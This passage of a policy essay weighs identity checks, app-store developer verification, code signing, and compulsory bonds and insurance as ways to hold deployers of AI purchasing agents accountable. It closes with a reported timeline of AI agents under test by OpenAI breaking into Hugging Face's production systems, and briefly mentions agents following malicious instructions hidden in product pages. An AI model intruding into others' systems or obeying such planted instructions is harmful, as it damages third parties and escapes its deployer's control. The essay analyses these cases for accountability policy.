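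Authentication could have done more for small senders than it has. A DKIM signature lets a receiver credit good behaviour to a domain, regardless of who used the server's address before or who uses neighbouring addresses. Google applies some sending limits per domain, but it also applies limits per network address. Many blocklists work only by address, which is why Madhavapeddy worked so hard to get a clean block of addresses. A wholesaler that checks Web Bot Auth signatures but still rejects agents from cheap hosting companies would repeat this problem.

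Google is less likely to mark a message as spam if the sender is in the recipient's contacts, much as a wholesaler could come to trust the lamp firm's signing key. A sender writing to someone for the first time doesn't have this advantage.

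## What happened when software developers had to register with app stores?

An app store reviews a program before anyone can install it, whereas a mail receiver judges each message as it arrives. If the store's owner also makes the phone's operating system, a refusal can keep the program off the phone entirely. Apple and Google both require developers to identify themselves. That requirement threatens volunteers and anonymous developers, but the biggest disputes have been about what else a store operator can demand once it controls access to the phone.

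A store operator can hold three powers at once:

- Checking identity: it learns who the developer is, and can cut off everything that developer has published.
- Reviewing software: it examines each program for malware, and often for features or content it doesn't allow.
- Controlling distribution: it decides whether users can get the program, by what route and at what price.

### How Apple tied security to commercial terms

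An iPhone developer proves their identity to Apple and pays $99 a year for an account. In most countries, the App Store is the only ordinary way to reach iPhone users. Apple reviews every app in the store and takes 15% or 30% of most sales of digital goods. A small developer with $100,000 of such sales would pay $15,000 at the lower rate, about 150 times the account fee.

In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to Fortnite to avoid Apple's commission. Apple removed the game the same day, and Epic sued. Apple defended its control of distribution mainly on security grounds. In her 2021 judgment, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that allowing apps from anywhere would probably make iPhones less secure. But she found that Apple could get similar protection by reviewing apps and leaving their distribution to others.

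Apple already does something like this on Macs. The developer signs a program with a certificate from Apple and uploads it for an automated malware scan, which Apple calls notarisation. The developer can then sell the program on any website, and Apple takes no commission. Epic still lost most of its case against Apple, partly because it hadn't shown how Apple would be paid for its technology if iPhones worked the same way. An appeals court agreed in 2023.

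Epic won an order that let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. In 2024 Apple began allowing links to outside websites, but it charged up to 27% on the resulting purchases and showed users a full-screen warning first. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. Internal messages showed that staff had chosen wording for the warning because it sounded frightening. The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025, but ruled that Apple could charge some fee and sent the case back to set the amount.

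Apple's control of developer accounts gave it extra leverage in its dispute with Epic. The accounts exist to identify developers, but Apple used them to punish Epic, whose identity was not in doubt. It closed Epic's account in 2020, and in March 2024 it closed the account of Epic's Swedish subsidiary, which was planning a rival store. Apple cited Epic's earlier breach of contract as a reason not to trust the subsidiary. It restored the Swedish account within days, after the European Commission started asking questions.

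The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones since March 2024. Apple still checks every app offered through them, using an iPhone version of notarisation that includes some human review. In June 2024 it refused to notarise UTM SE, a free program that runs old PC software, but approved it the next month. Under the commercial terms Apple first set for the new system, a company whose free app had two million installations in a year could owe €500,000, and anyone opening a store needed a bank's letter of credit for €1 million.

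In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers. It also reached a preliminary finding that Apple's terms discouraged developers from using other stores. Apple appealed the fine and said it would replace the charge per installation with a 5% commission. The owner of Setapp Mobile, one of the first alternative stores, still closed it in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complicated and shifting terms.

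### What Google requires of Android developers

Android phones have always allowed sideloading, or installing apps from outside the phone's main store. Google is now adding a developer identity check for apps from every source. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) compares it to an ID check at an airport, which is separate from the bag search. Google confirms who the developer is but does not review the app. This check is therefore the closest recent case to a rule that AI agents must show who runs them.

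The rule covers "certified" devices, which come with Google's own services. According to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026), F-Droid, a nonprofit store for open-source apps, puts these at more than 95% of Android devices outside China. A developer has three options, described in Google's *Android developer verification*, a guide for developers:

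| | Full account | Limited account | No registration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fee | $25 | None | None |
| Proof of identity | Official documents | None; an email account is enough | None |
| Who can install the app | Anyone | People with up to 50 authorised devices | People who have turned on the "advanced flow" or install from a computer |

For a full account, an individual may need a photo ID and proof of address. An organisation needs registration documents and a representative's ID, according to Google's *Android Developer Verification*, which lists the documents by country. The organisation also needs a D-U-N-S number, a free business identifier that can take 28 days to arrive. The developer then registers each app by uploading a copy signed with their private key. If the lamp firm wrote an app for its customers, it could probably complete these steps in a few weeks for $25.

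The advanced flow lets experienced users install unregistered apps. They turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They then confirm their identity to the phone and allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Google's *Frequently asked questions* explains that restarting cuts off a scammer who is watching or on a call with the user, and that the delay gives the victim time to think. Users have to do this only once per account, even if they change phones.

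People can also install unregistered apps without waiting by using the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool that sends apps to a device from a computer. Google exempts apps that employers install on phones they manage, and doesn't apply the checks to devices in countries under sanctions.

### Google's malware figures

Google justifies the rule by comparing malware on its own store, Google Play, with malware from other sources. Frey reported that an analysis had found over 50 times more malware from internet sideloading than on Google Play. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026), the March post that opened registration to everyone, put the figure at over 90 times. Google did not explain in either announcement whether it had counted apps, installations or infected phones, so the rise from 50 to 90 is hard to interpret.

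In a 2018 security report, Google found harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play, and eight times as often on devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. People who do this may be more careless or want riskier apps, so the source of the apps might not explain the whole difference.

A study by the security company NortonLifeLock and the IMDEA Software Institute covered 12 million devices over four months in 2019. According to the Indian news outlet NDTV, it found that 67.2% of malicious installations came from Google Play and 10.4% from other app stores. The researchers attributed this to Play's huge volume and thought its defences mostly worked. An app from Play was still safer on average, but a rule aimed only at other sources would have missed most of the malicious installations in that study.

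The figures don't isolate the effect of identity checks, either. Google checks who publishes on Play, reviews the apps and can remove them. The gap between Play and the rest of the internet reflects all three practices, but the new rule extends only the identity check. The figures also reveal little about F-Droid, which examines the source code of the apps it offers. According to Google, more than 95% of installations of the malware most closely linked to financial fraud came through web browsers, messaging apps and file managers.

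Mandatory identity should help most against criminals who publish many apps. Suppose a scammer runs 20 fake banking apps and Google catches one. If the apps are anonymous, Google has to find the other 19 separately. If one account registered them all, Google can block them together. Winaero, a technology news site, reports that blocking does extend to every app linked to an account. The scammer could instead open 20 accounts, which would cost $2,500 at $25 each plus, say, $100 for each stolen identity. That would deter someone who earns little from each app, but not someone who can empty a few bank accounts before Google notices.

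Google Play offers the nearest thing to a test, because Google tightened identity checks there in 2023. Frey wrote that Google had seen firsthand how helpful the checks were, but gave no comparison of repeat offences before and after. According to its yearly reviews, Google banned 173,000 developer accounts from Play in 2022, 333,000 in 2023 and 158,000 in 2024. The drop after 2023 is consistent with fewer offenders coming back, but the 2024 total was only slightly lower than the 2022 total. Google also started requiring developers with new personal accounts to test their apps with a group of users before publishing, which would also have deterred some scammers.

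### The objections of F-Droid and Keep Android Open

F-Droid compiles many of its apps from public source code and signs them with its own key. Registration works only if each app has an owner who holds the key and is willing to identify themselves. According to It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer*, F-Droid can't force volunteers to register with Google, and if it registered their apps itself, it would be claiming exclusive ownership of other people's work. A $25 discount wouldn't solve either problem. In *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*, Ticong (2025) reports F-Droid's warning that the rule would create a "choke point" and could end the store.

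Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, objects that developers must pay Google, accept its terms and hand over government ID before strangers can easily install their work. It argues that malware authors can register while dissidents often can't. Google has promised not to publish registrants' personal details, but it will answer lawful requests from governments. Someone who writes a tool for evading censorship may fear those requests, and a limited account for 50 devices would be of little use to them.

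The campaign describes the advanced flow as nine steps designed to ensure that almost nobody finishes. It also points out that the flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without releasing a new version of Android. The campaign's slogan that there is "no opt-out" is wrong, because the advanced flow is one, but it depends on Google continuing to offer it. The 24-hour wait also hurts small developers, because a user who needs an app the same day will install a registered one instead.

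Google changed the plan considerably after these complaints. The first announcement promised a separate account type for students and hobbyists but did not mention the advanced flow. Google added the flow and launched both in August 2026. It later raised the limit on those accounts from 20 devices to 50. Google also built tools that let an outside app store register apps with a developer's permission. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026), a June post, describes these tools. Google also published a guide to registering apps from open-source stores.

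These tools should help an F-Droid developer who is willing to identify themselves. They don't help if the developer refuses or has lost interest in the app, or if nobody can establish who owns it. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) cites a poll of an Android news site's readers in which 82% called the new process overkill or said it made Android less open. These readers probably sideload much more than most people.

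### What has happened since enforcement began

Enforcement started on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule covered only apps from seven stores: Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Google had originally said that it would apply to any app on a certified device in those countries. F-Droid isn't one of the seven stores, so the rule hasn't yet affected it. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) reported that F-Droid was preparing a completely rewritten version of its app that month.

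The first two months are therefore a poor test of either side's claims. The rule doesn't yet cover the web downloads that Google blames for most financial malware, so it can't have done much to stop them. It also doesn't yet cover the independent stores whose developers have the most to lose.

The worldwide rollout of Android developer verification will be a better test. Google plans to start it with the same seven distributors in January 2027 and extend it to every install source over several months (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that developers have registered millions of apps, which account for over 99% of installations. Google estimates that registering an app takes less than ten minutes.

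The 99% figure shows that most users will notice nothing, but it is a poor measure of how many developers the rule will exclude, because popular apps dominate any count of installations. If 10,000 volunteers each had an app with 300 users, their three million installations would be too few to change the rounded percentage. The apps that disappeared around the time of the GDPR were also numerous but little used.

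### Code signing on desktop computers

Windows has had a softer version of these rules for years. Anyone can publish a Windows program without registering, but Microsoft's SmartScreen warns users about programs it doesn't recognise. To sign a program, a developer typically pays a certificate authority a few hundred dollars a year, and since 2023 the private key has had to be kept in secure hardware. Microsoft sells a cheaper signing service for about $10 a month, but only to developers in some countries. The nonprofit SignPath Foundation signs some open-source projects for free.

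Paying doesn't remove the warning immediately. SmartScreen's warnings depend on how many people have downloaded a file and on the publisher's reputation, so a correctly signed program from a new firm can still trigger one. The signature lets the firm carry its reputation from one version to the next, whereas each new version of an unsigned program starts with none. Users can click past the warning in a few seconds unless their employer has disabled that option.

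The Mac is somewhat stricter. A developer needs the $99 account to notarise a program, and since 2024 users have had to go into the system settings to approve one that isn't notarised before they can open it. An individual on Windows or a Mac can still write software anonymously and find an audience, although the warnings will scare off some users.

Determined attackers on both systems have gotten around signatures by stealing keys from honest companies or registering their own companies to get certificates. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware makers. A signature made with a stolen key is worse than no signature in one respect, because it leads investigators to the wrong company.

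### Separating the two kinds of harm

A simple test is to ask whether the developer's problem would remain if the store operator stopped checking identities but kept its other powers.

| Who loses | What stands in the way | Would the problem remain without the identity check? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epic, which wanted its own payment system | Apple's commercial terms | Yes |
| UTM SE, while Apple refused it | Apple's review of what the app does | Yes |
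| A small store that can't afford Google's fast route | A yearly fee | Yes |
| A volunteer who won't give Google their ID | The identity check | No |
| Users of an app whose author has disappeared | Nobody can register it | No |

Google's fast route is its new Registered App Stores programme. Slashdot's *Google Begins Certifying Registered App Stores For Android* (2026), quoting the news site Ars Technica, reports that approved stores get one-click installation and can update apps silently. Stores pay $10,000 a year and must pay before Google reviews their application. The programme opened on 1 December 2026 in dozens of countries, mostly outside the United States and Europe.

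That fee is 400 times what a developer pays to register, and it is due every year. A nonprofit store that gives apps away has no sales to pay it from. The programme therefore raises rivals' costs far more than the identity check does. In a separate case brought by Epic, a court in the United States ordered Google to carry competing stores inside Google Play. RevenueCat, which sells billing software to app developers, puts the charge there at $5,000 upfront plus $5,000 a year. By late October only one such store, Aptoide, was available there.

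The identity check can burden developers more than the fee suggests. EU law requires traders to publish their contact details, and in February 2025 Apple removed apps from its European store if their developers hadn't declared whether they were traders. The analytics company Appfigures counted more than 135,000 removals. Many of those apps were probably abandoned, and their developers could have kept them up by filling in a form. But some people who write apps at home may have left to avoid publishing their address. Google's rule is milder because it keeps the developer's documents private.

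For an ordinary small business, the identity check is a nuisance, but the terms of distribution are a serious threat. For an anonymous developer or a loosely organised volunteer project, the identity check can be enough to keep them out, even when it's free. The check plausibly reduces malware, but the evidence is thin. It comes mostly from statements by the company that runs the scheme and from comparisons that don't separate the effect of identity checks from that of app review.

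### How agents differ from apps

No single store controls access to all the services an agent might use. If one wholesaler refuses the lamp firm's agent, the firm can try the other eleven, whereas an app that Google blocks loses the normal route to nearly every Android phone outside China. A traffic filter used by all twelve wholesalers could have nearly as much power as Google, much as browser makers can decide which certificate authorities stay in business. But each wholesaler could still change the filter's settings or buy another filter, while a phone's owner can't easily replace Android.

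App and agent registration also differ in who bears the risk. Google can offer an advanced flow because the person who accepts an unregistered app is the one whose phone it might damage. When the lamp firm runs an unregistered agent, the wholesaler bears much of the risk. The firm can't accept that risk on the wholesaler's behalf, so the relying service would have to be the one to opt out. A wholesaler has less reason to do that than an enthusiast who badly wants a particular app.

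Finally, Android registers the publisher of a program but not its users. That makes sense for an app that works much the same on a million phones, but an agent's conduct depends heavily on its deployer, who chooses its model, instructions and spending limits. If a law copied Android and registered the developers of agent software, the lamp firm could run a registered copy of OpenClaw and the wholesaler still wouldn't know whom to call about 20,000 unwanted sockets. Open-source agents written by volunteers would also face the same problem as F-Droid.

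## What would a compulsory bond or insurance do to small deployers?

Suppose the wholesaler traces the agent behind the 20,000 unwanted sockets to the lamp firm. It sues the firm for $100,000 and wins, but the firm has only $30,000. Because the firm is a limited company, the wholesaler probably can't recover the other $70,000 from the owners' savings. A compulsory bond or insurance policy could cover that loss, but small deployers may find this the hardest requirement to meet, because the price of a bond depends partly on how much money the deployer has.

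### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call people or firms "judgment-proof" if they can't pay in full for harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that this makes harm more likely as well as leaving victims short of money. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, so they take on too many risky activities and too little care. In simplified form, they choose the level of care that minimises

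```
cost of care + chance of harm × smaller of (harm, own assets)
```

The best choice for everyone together would count the full harm.

For example, suppose a safeguard costs the lamp firm $1,200 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 5% to 2%. It prevents $3,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But it saves the owners only $900, because they can't lose more than $30,000. Their decision depends on the legal rule and on what an insurer can see:

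| Situation | Firm's expected cost without the safeguard | With it | Does the firm buy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liable for any harm, uninsured | $1,500 | $1,800 | No |
| Liable only if careless, uninsured | $1,500 | $1,200 | Yes |
| Liable for any harm, must insure, insurer can check for the safeguard | $5,000 | $3,200 | Yes |
| Liable for any harm, must insure, insurer can't check | $5,000 | $6,200 | No |

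The firm is unlikely to insure voluntarily, because 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Compulsory insurance solves this and guarantees that victims get paid. It also gives the firm the right incentive if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, the firm may become more careless than before. For example, uninsured owners would have bought the safeguard for $600 because it would have saved them $900, but fully insured owners who pay the same premium either way have no financial reason to buy it.

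A bond weakens the incentive less than insurance does. After paying the wholesaler, the surety (the company that issues the bond) can demand its money back from the lamp firm, so the owners still have their $30,000 at stake. The surety risks losing whatever the firm can't repay.

Shavell also warns against simply requiring everyone to have a minimum amount of assets. In one example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but its expected losses are only about $100,000 because accidents are rare. Requiring operators to own $2 million would exclude people who could pay the $100,000 and might be reasonably careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) extends this concern to insurance requirements, which can also keep out people with few assets.

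### How a surety prices a bond

A surety's yearly premium is a percentage of the bond's face value. The surety expects the customer to repay any claim it pays, so the percentage depends heavily on the customer's credit and finances. It may also ask a financially weak applicant for collateral, such as cash that it holds while the bond is in force.

Prices for the $75,000 bond that American freight brokers need vary widely. A bond seller's page, *Freight broker surety bond amount increased to $75,000*, advertises bonds from $938 a year, or 1.25% of the bond amount. *Registration and Financial Security Requirements for Brokers of Property and Freight Forwarders* (2015), a decision by the US trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, includes prices reported by commenters. Werner Enterprises, a large trucking company, said it paid $338. Sue Cuthbertson, a small broker,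 paid $3,500. Another commenter was quoted $3,500, which the same company later cut to $1,300.

Collateral can matter more than the premium. Gilstrap (2025), in *Direct Testimony of Trevor Gilstrap*, an insurance broker's evidence on bonds for oil and gas wells in New Mexico, describes one of the hardest surety markets of the witness's career, in which bonds without collateral have largely disappeared. The table compares Werner's actual terms with illustrative terms for the lamp firm:

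| For a $75,000 bond | Werner | Lamp firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly premium | $338 (0.45%) | $3,750 (5%) |
| Collateral | None assumed | $37,500 |
| Yearly cost of tying up the collateral, at 10% | $0 | $3,750 |
| Total yearly cost | $338 | $7,500 |

The lamp firm would pay about $21 for each evening's work. It also doesn't have $37,500, so the surety would probably refuse to bond the firm. The earlier cost formula, F/q + v, assumed that every deployer had the same fixed cost F. With a bond, F may be 22 times higher for the small deployer, which also has fewer tasks to spread it over.

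Werner argued that companies facing high premiums may be the ones customers most need protection from. This is partly right, since a firm with no money is more likely to leave its bills unpaid. But poor credit is only a rough guide to how carefully a firm runs an agent. The lamp firm could have excellent safeguards and still pay 5% because it opened last year.

### The US freight broker bond

Freight brokers find trucks for companies that need to ship goods. The shipper usually pays the broker, who pays the trucking company, so a dishonest or bankrupt broker can leave a trucker unpaid. The bond pays truckers and shippers in such cases. Congress raised it from $10,000 to $75,000, effective October 2013. The old amount dated from the 1970s and, according to a trucking industry study, had satisfied only 13% of truckers' claims.

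FMCSA counted 21,375 active registered brokers in September 2013 and 13,839 in December, a fall of 35%. A year later the number had partly recovered to 15,471. The number of freight forwarders, who also take responsibility for the goods and needed the same bond, fell by 61%.

Many of the brokers who disappeared had been doing little or no business. *Bond Fallout Could Mean One-Third Fewer Brokers in 2014* (Greene, 2013), written for the online freight marketplace DAT, reported that only a few brokers on DAT's network had lost their registration and that posted loads were at a seasonal record. The brokers' trade association also blamed an out-of-date database, according to CCJ's *Thousands of brokers lose authority but is it due to bond increase*, but the association had supported the higher bond and so had a reason to play down the losses.

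Entry eventually recovered. Estimates in FMCSA's *Broker and Freight Forwarder Financial Responsibility* (2023) imply that there were about 33,000 brokers in 2022, far more than before the increase. Fretwell reports in *Thousands of Freight Brokers Continue to Close in 2024* that more than 4,000 had closed since the 2022 peak, but that the total was still 13% higher than before the pandemic boom. The boom and nine years of inflation, which reduced the real value of the $75,000 bond, both made entry easier.

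A group representing small brokers had predicted that a few large ones would gain market power and raise prices. FMCSA found no evidence of this by 2015. Some small businesses also supported the bond. An association of truckers who own their vehicles argued that a bigger bond would make its members more willing to work with brokers they didn't know. This is also the best argument for bonding agents, because a wholesaler that is sure of being paid has less reason to insist on a well-known provider.

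The higher bond may still have excluded brokers who could have paid for the losses they were likely to cause. FMCSA estimated in 2023 that about 1.3% of brokers have a claim paid from their bond or trust fund each year. Even if every payment used the full $75,000, the average would be $975 per broker, well below Cuthbertson's $3,500 premium. The comparison is rough because new brokers presumably fail more often than established ones and sureties have running costs.

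#### Fraud after the increase

The bond didn't end fraud. By 2023, a common complaint was "double-brokering", in which a trucking company accepts a load, secretly passes it to another trucker, and keeps the money. The broker may have paid in full and done nothing wrong. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *New FMCSA Regulation Targets Fraudulent and Insolvent Freight Brokers*, the brokers' association blamed much of a "fraud epidemic" on dishonest providers of the trust funds that brokers can use instead of bonds. FMCSA lacked the data to estimate how much its 2023 reforms would reduce losses, so the effect of the original increase on fraud is uncertain too.

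The 2023 rule kept the required amount at $75,000 but made the requirement harder to evade. Loan and finance companies can no longer provide trust funds, which can now hold only cash, Treasury bonds and certain bank letters of credit. If a claim takes a broker's security below $75,000, the broker must top it up within about a week or lose permission to operate. FMCSA estimated that the stricter trust rules could force out at most 17% of brokers, though it expected most or all of those affected to raise the money. *Broker Financial Responsibility Rule Delayed* (Lockridge, 2025) reports that some deadlines moved back by a year, and Avalon's *Updated FMCSA Financial Responsibility Rules* (2026) gives 16 January 2026 as the date of full effect.

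A similar top-up rule for agents would be a bigger problem for the lamp firm than for companies the size of Werner. A single $5,000 claim could stop the lamp firm's agent from working until the owners raised another $5,000.

### Oil and gas bonds in Texas

Better evidence comes from Texas, which began requiring every oil and gas producer to have a bond or equivalent security in March 2002. The bond helps pay for plugging old wells, which can pollute groundwater if a bankrupt company abandons them. Producers had to comply at their next yearly licence renewal. The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare similar producers before and after the requirement applied to them.

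Boomhower's *Online Appendix* shows that the rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by about 5 or 6 percentage points, from roughly 10%. Nearly all of the extra exits were among smaller producers:

| Producers that left | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Production by the smaller 80% of firms fell by about 5% when they became subject to the rule. Production did not measurably drop at licence renewal in the three years before or after, so renewal itself is unlikely to have been the cause.

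The environmental benefits were large. Producers leaving the industry abandoned about 3 unplugged wells a month, down from about 16, and violations of state rules fell by about 23%. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, explains that premiums reflected each producer's finances and safety record, and that the small drillers with the worst records left. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

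So the Texas bond reduced harm partly by making the industry more concentrated. It put small producers out of business, but many of them had been leaving their clean-up costs to the public. A bond for agents could be defended the same way only if small deployers caused disproportionate harm and sureties could tell the careful ones from the careless. Sureties can check a driller's inspection history, but most self-hosted agents have no comparable record.

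### Bonds and insurance for AI agents

The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for AI in October 2020. Operators of high-risk systems would have been liable for harm even if they weren't careless, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of the liability law it proposed in 2022, then withdrew that proposal in 2025. In the United States, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for compulsory insurance for advanced AI, mainly to deal with catastrophic risks that no developer could pay for. Neither proposal was designed for purchasing agents.

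Chan and colleagues write that companies may want assurances, such as insurance, before giving agents valuable work, partly because developers can't yet make agents reliably resist manipulation. Insurance would become compulsory in practice if wholesalers began to refuse uninsured agents.

Another option is a stake, money that the deployer deposits and loses if its agent causes harm. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, allows a related arrangement in which outside checkers stake money on their verification of an agent's work. A stake could let a hobbyist offer security without revealing their name. But the deployer must deposit the whole sum, whereas a bond may require only a premium. If capital costs 10% a year, tying up $75,000 costs $7,500 a year, though a $2,000 stake would cost only $200.

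The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions could hurt small firms most, because a two-person company usually buys a standard policy and can't negotiate the wording.

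Meanwhile, specialist firms were selling the missing cover. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays for certain losses if an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. Both require someone to examine the system first, so they favour large deployers for the same reason a costly audit does.

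#### Hosted and modified agents

An insurer would probably find a popular hosted agent easier to price than the lamp firm's. If 10,000 businesses use the same agent, the insurer can count their losses and estimate next year's. The provider keeps logs, fixes faults for everyone and may agree to share the cost of claims. The lamp firm's retrained copy of Qwen has one user and no claims history, and its behaviour may change with the next retraining. The insurer could refuse to cover it or charge more because the risk is uncertain.

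However, the insurer can limit its losses without understanding the model. It could require a spending cap that the agent can't alter, human approval for unusual orders, and a full log of the agent's actions. These are easier to check than the effects of retraining. Shavell's argument suggests that an insurer should base its premium on precautions it can observe, so a self-hosted agent with a firm $2,000 limit might be cheaper to insure than a hosted agent with access to the whole bank account.

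An agent's popularity also creates a risk for insurers. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a year. The expected total is $1 million, or $100 per business, whether or not the losses are related. If the losses are independent, about 100 businesses will make a claim, and more than 130 claims would be very unusual. If every business uses the same agent and the losses come from a single bad update that hits them all at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $100 million.

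If keeping money in reserve costs 5% a year, that adds about $1.50 to each premium in the independent case and almost $500 in the other. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from one AI provider's mistake.

This could make a varied collection of self-hosted agents attractive to insurers, but only if the agents really differ. Thousands of modified copies of Qwen might all follow the same malicious instruction hidden in a product page. Deployers of open-weight models don't all receive a faulty update at once, though some will also be slow to install a fix. An insurer could protect itself by capping what it pays for any one event, but victims would then not be fully compensated in the events that caused losses for the most people.

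### Flat bonds and the alternatives

A flat $75,000 bond is too much for a firm with one agent and far too little for a provider with a million customers. One commenter on the freight bond wanted a gradual increase starting at $20,000 for established brokers, and another wanted large brokers to pay $25,000 for each of their human agents. FMCSA replied that it had no power to waive an amount that Congress had fixed for the whole industry.

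With a $2,000 cap on each order and at most one order a day to each of its twelve wholesalers, the lamp firm's agent can spend no more than $24,000 in an evening. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that it loses the whole amount, so the expected loss is $240. The alternatives might then cost the firm:

| Type of cover | Illustrative terms | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat $75,000 bond | 5% premium and half the amount as collateral | $7,500 |
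| Bond scaled to $24,000 | Same terms | $2,400 |
| Pool of small deployers | Expected loss plus $60 for reserves and administration | $300 |
| Cover bought for each evening's orders | $1 an evening | $365 |

Scaling the bond to transaction value lowers the cost considerably, but someone has to confirm that the agent can't exceed its limit, which wholesalers could do by checking a delegation credential. Order value is also a poor guide to some harms, since an agent that buys $50 of sockets could still leak a customer database. A scaled bond can also have too high a minimum. Texas let producers choose between a bond based on well depth and a blanket bond that rose from $25,000 for up to ten wells to $250,000 for 100 or more, but many small producers left. A fifth of Texas producers had yearly revenue below about $27,000, which is little more than the smallest blanket bond.

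In a pool, small deployers pay into a common fund that covers claims against any of them. Wyoming created a state-backed pool for small oil producers in 2026, after the federal government raised a bond requirement from $25,000 to $500,000, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026). If a pool's managers know its members, they can set fees close to each member's expected losses instead of judging members mainly by their credit. But careful members subsidise careless ones unless the pool charges the careless ones more or expels them, and an expelled deployer may be unable to get cover elsewhere. If the members' agents are all built on the same model, many could also fail at once and exhaust the fund within a week, which is a good reason for a state or a large insurer to back it.

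Buying cover for each transaction would replace most of the fixed cost with a cost per task, which gives large providers little advantage. Whoever sold the cover would have to price it within seconds and avoid attracting mainly fraudsters, so they would need information about both the deployer and the order. A card network or large marketplace has that information and already handles payment disputes. It could sell cover cheaply at checkout, but the lamp firm would once again need the network's or marketplace's approval.

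## How much safety does traceability buy?

The main safety argument for identity requirements is traceability, the ability to link an agent's action to the party responsible for it. Traceability could let people stop a faulty agent sooner, help victims get compensation, and deter deployers who expect to be caught. For example, a wholesaler can sue a lamp firm over its agent's order for sockets, or claim on the firm's bond, only if it can find out whose agent placed the order.

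Stopping an agent takes the least information. Suppose a fault makes the lamp firm's agent place unwanted orders that cost its wholesalers $500 an hour in total. Each wholesaler can block the agent from its own site, but only the owners can switch it off for everyone. If the wholesalers take three days to find the owners, the damage reaches $36,000. If the agent's signature leads to an emergency contact who gets it switched off within two hours, the damage is at most $1,000. The owners don't have to reveal their names for this to work, as long as the contact can be reached.

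Compensation requires a legal name and a party that can pay. Deterrence is the most demanding of the three, because deployers have to expect consequences for causing harm, and the worst of them can choose not to identify themselves.

### The deterrence chain

The chance that an identity requirement leads to a sanction for a harmful act is roughly

```
chance of a sanction = s × r × p
```

where s is the share of harmful agents that show a true identity, r is the chance that victims or the authorities can use that identity to reach the responsible party, and p is the chance of a sanction once they do. A sanction could be a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of access to a service. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

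| | s | r | p | Chance of a sanction | Average cost of a $100,000 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest deployer whose agent malfunctions | 90% | 90% | 50% | 40.5% | $40,500 |
| Deliberate attacker | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% | $500 |

An honest deployer facing an average cost of $40,500 has a strong reason to buy safeguards. The lamp firm has a weaker reason because it has only $30,000 to lose, but an average cost of $12,150 is still a lot for two people. An attacker who hopes to steal $5,000 can ignore an average cost of $500.

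Better policing would do little to deter attackers. Even if the police could reach every attacker who showed a true identity, the chance of a sanction would rise only from 0.5% to 1%. Attackers also choose whether to show their true identity, and they have more reason to hide it as enforcement against identified agents improves.

Services could refuse every agent without an identity, but attackers would then use stolen or borrowed identities. Even if the police never traced anyone, the cost of these identities would deter people who earn little from each account, but not someone who can steal $5,000 at a time, as with fake banking apps.

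The formula overstates the benefit in one respect, because victims could trace some agents without any new rule. The lamp firm's wholesalers already have its account details and delivery address. An agent ID would add more when an agent deals with strangers, for example by emailing them or loading thousands of pages from a small website.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a useful test of traceability because the deployer was a well-known company that eventually came forward. The date of the intrusion given below comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. The other dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from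 OpenAI's public statement (2026) and later technical report.

| July 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 11 | The agents attack Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and contained an intrusion by AI agents, without knowing which model they used, and has told law enforcement |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
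| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring software raises an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, which nothing yet connects to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence of its agents' involvement, and the two companies compare records |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

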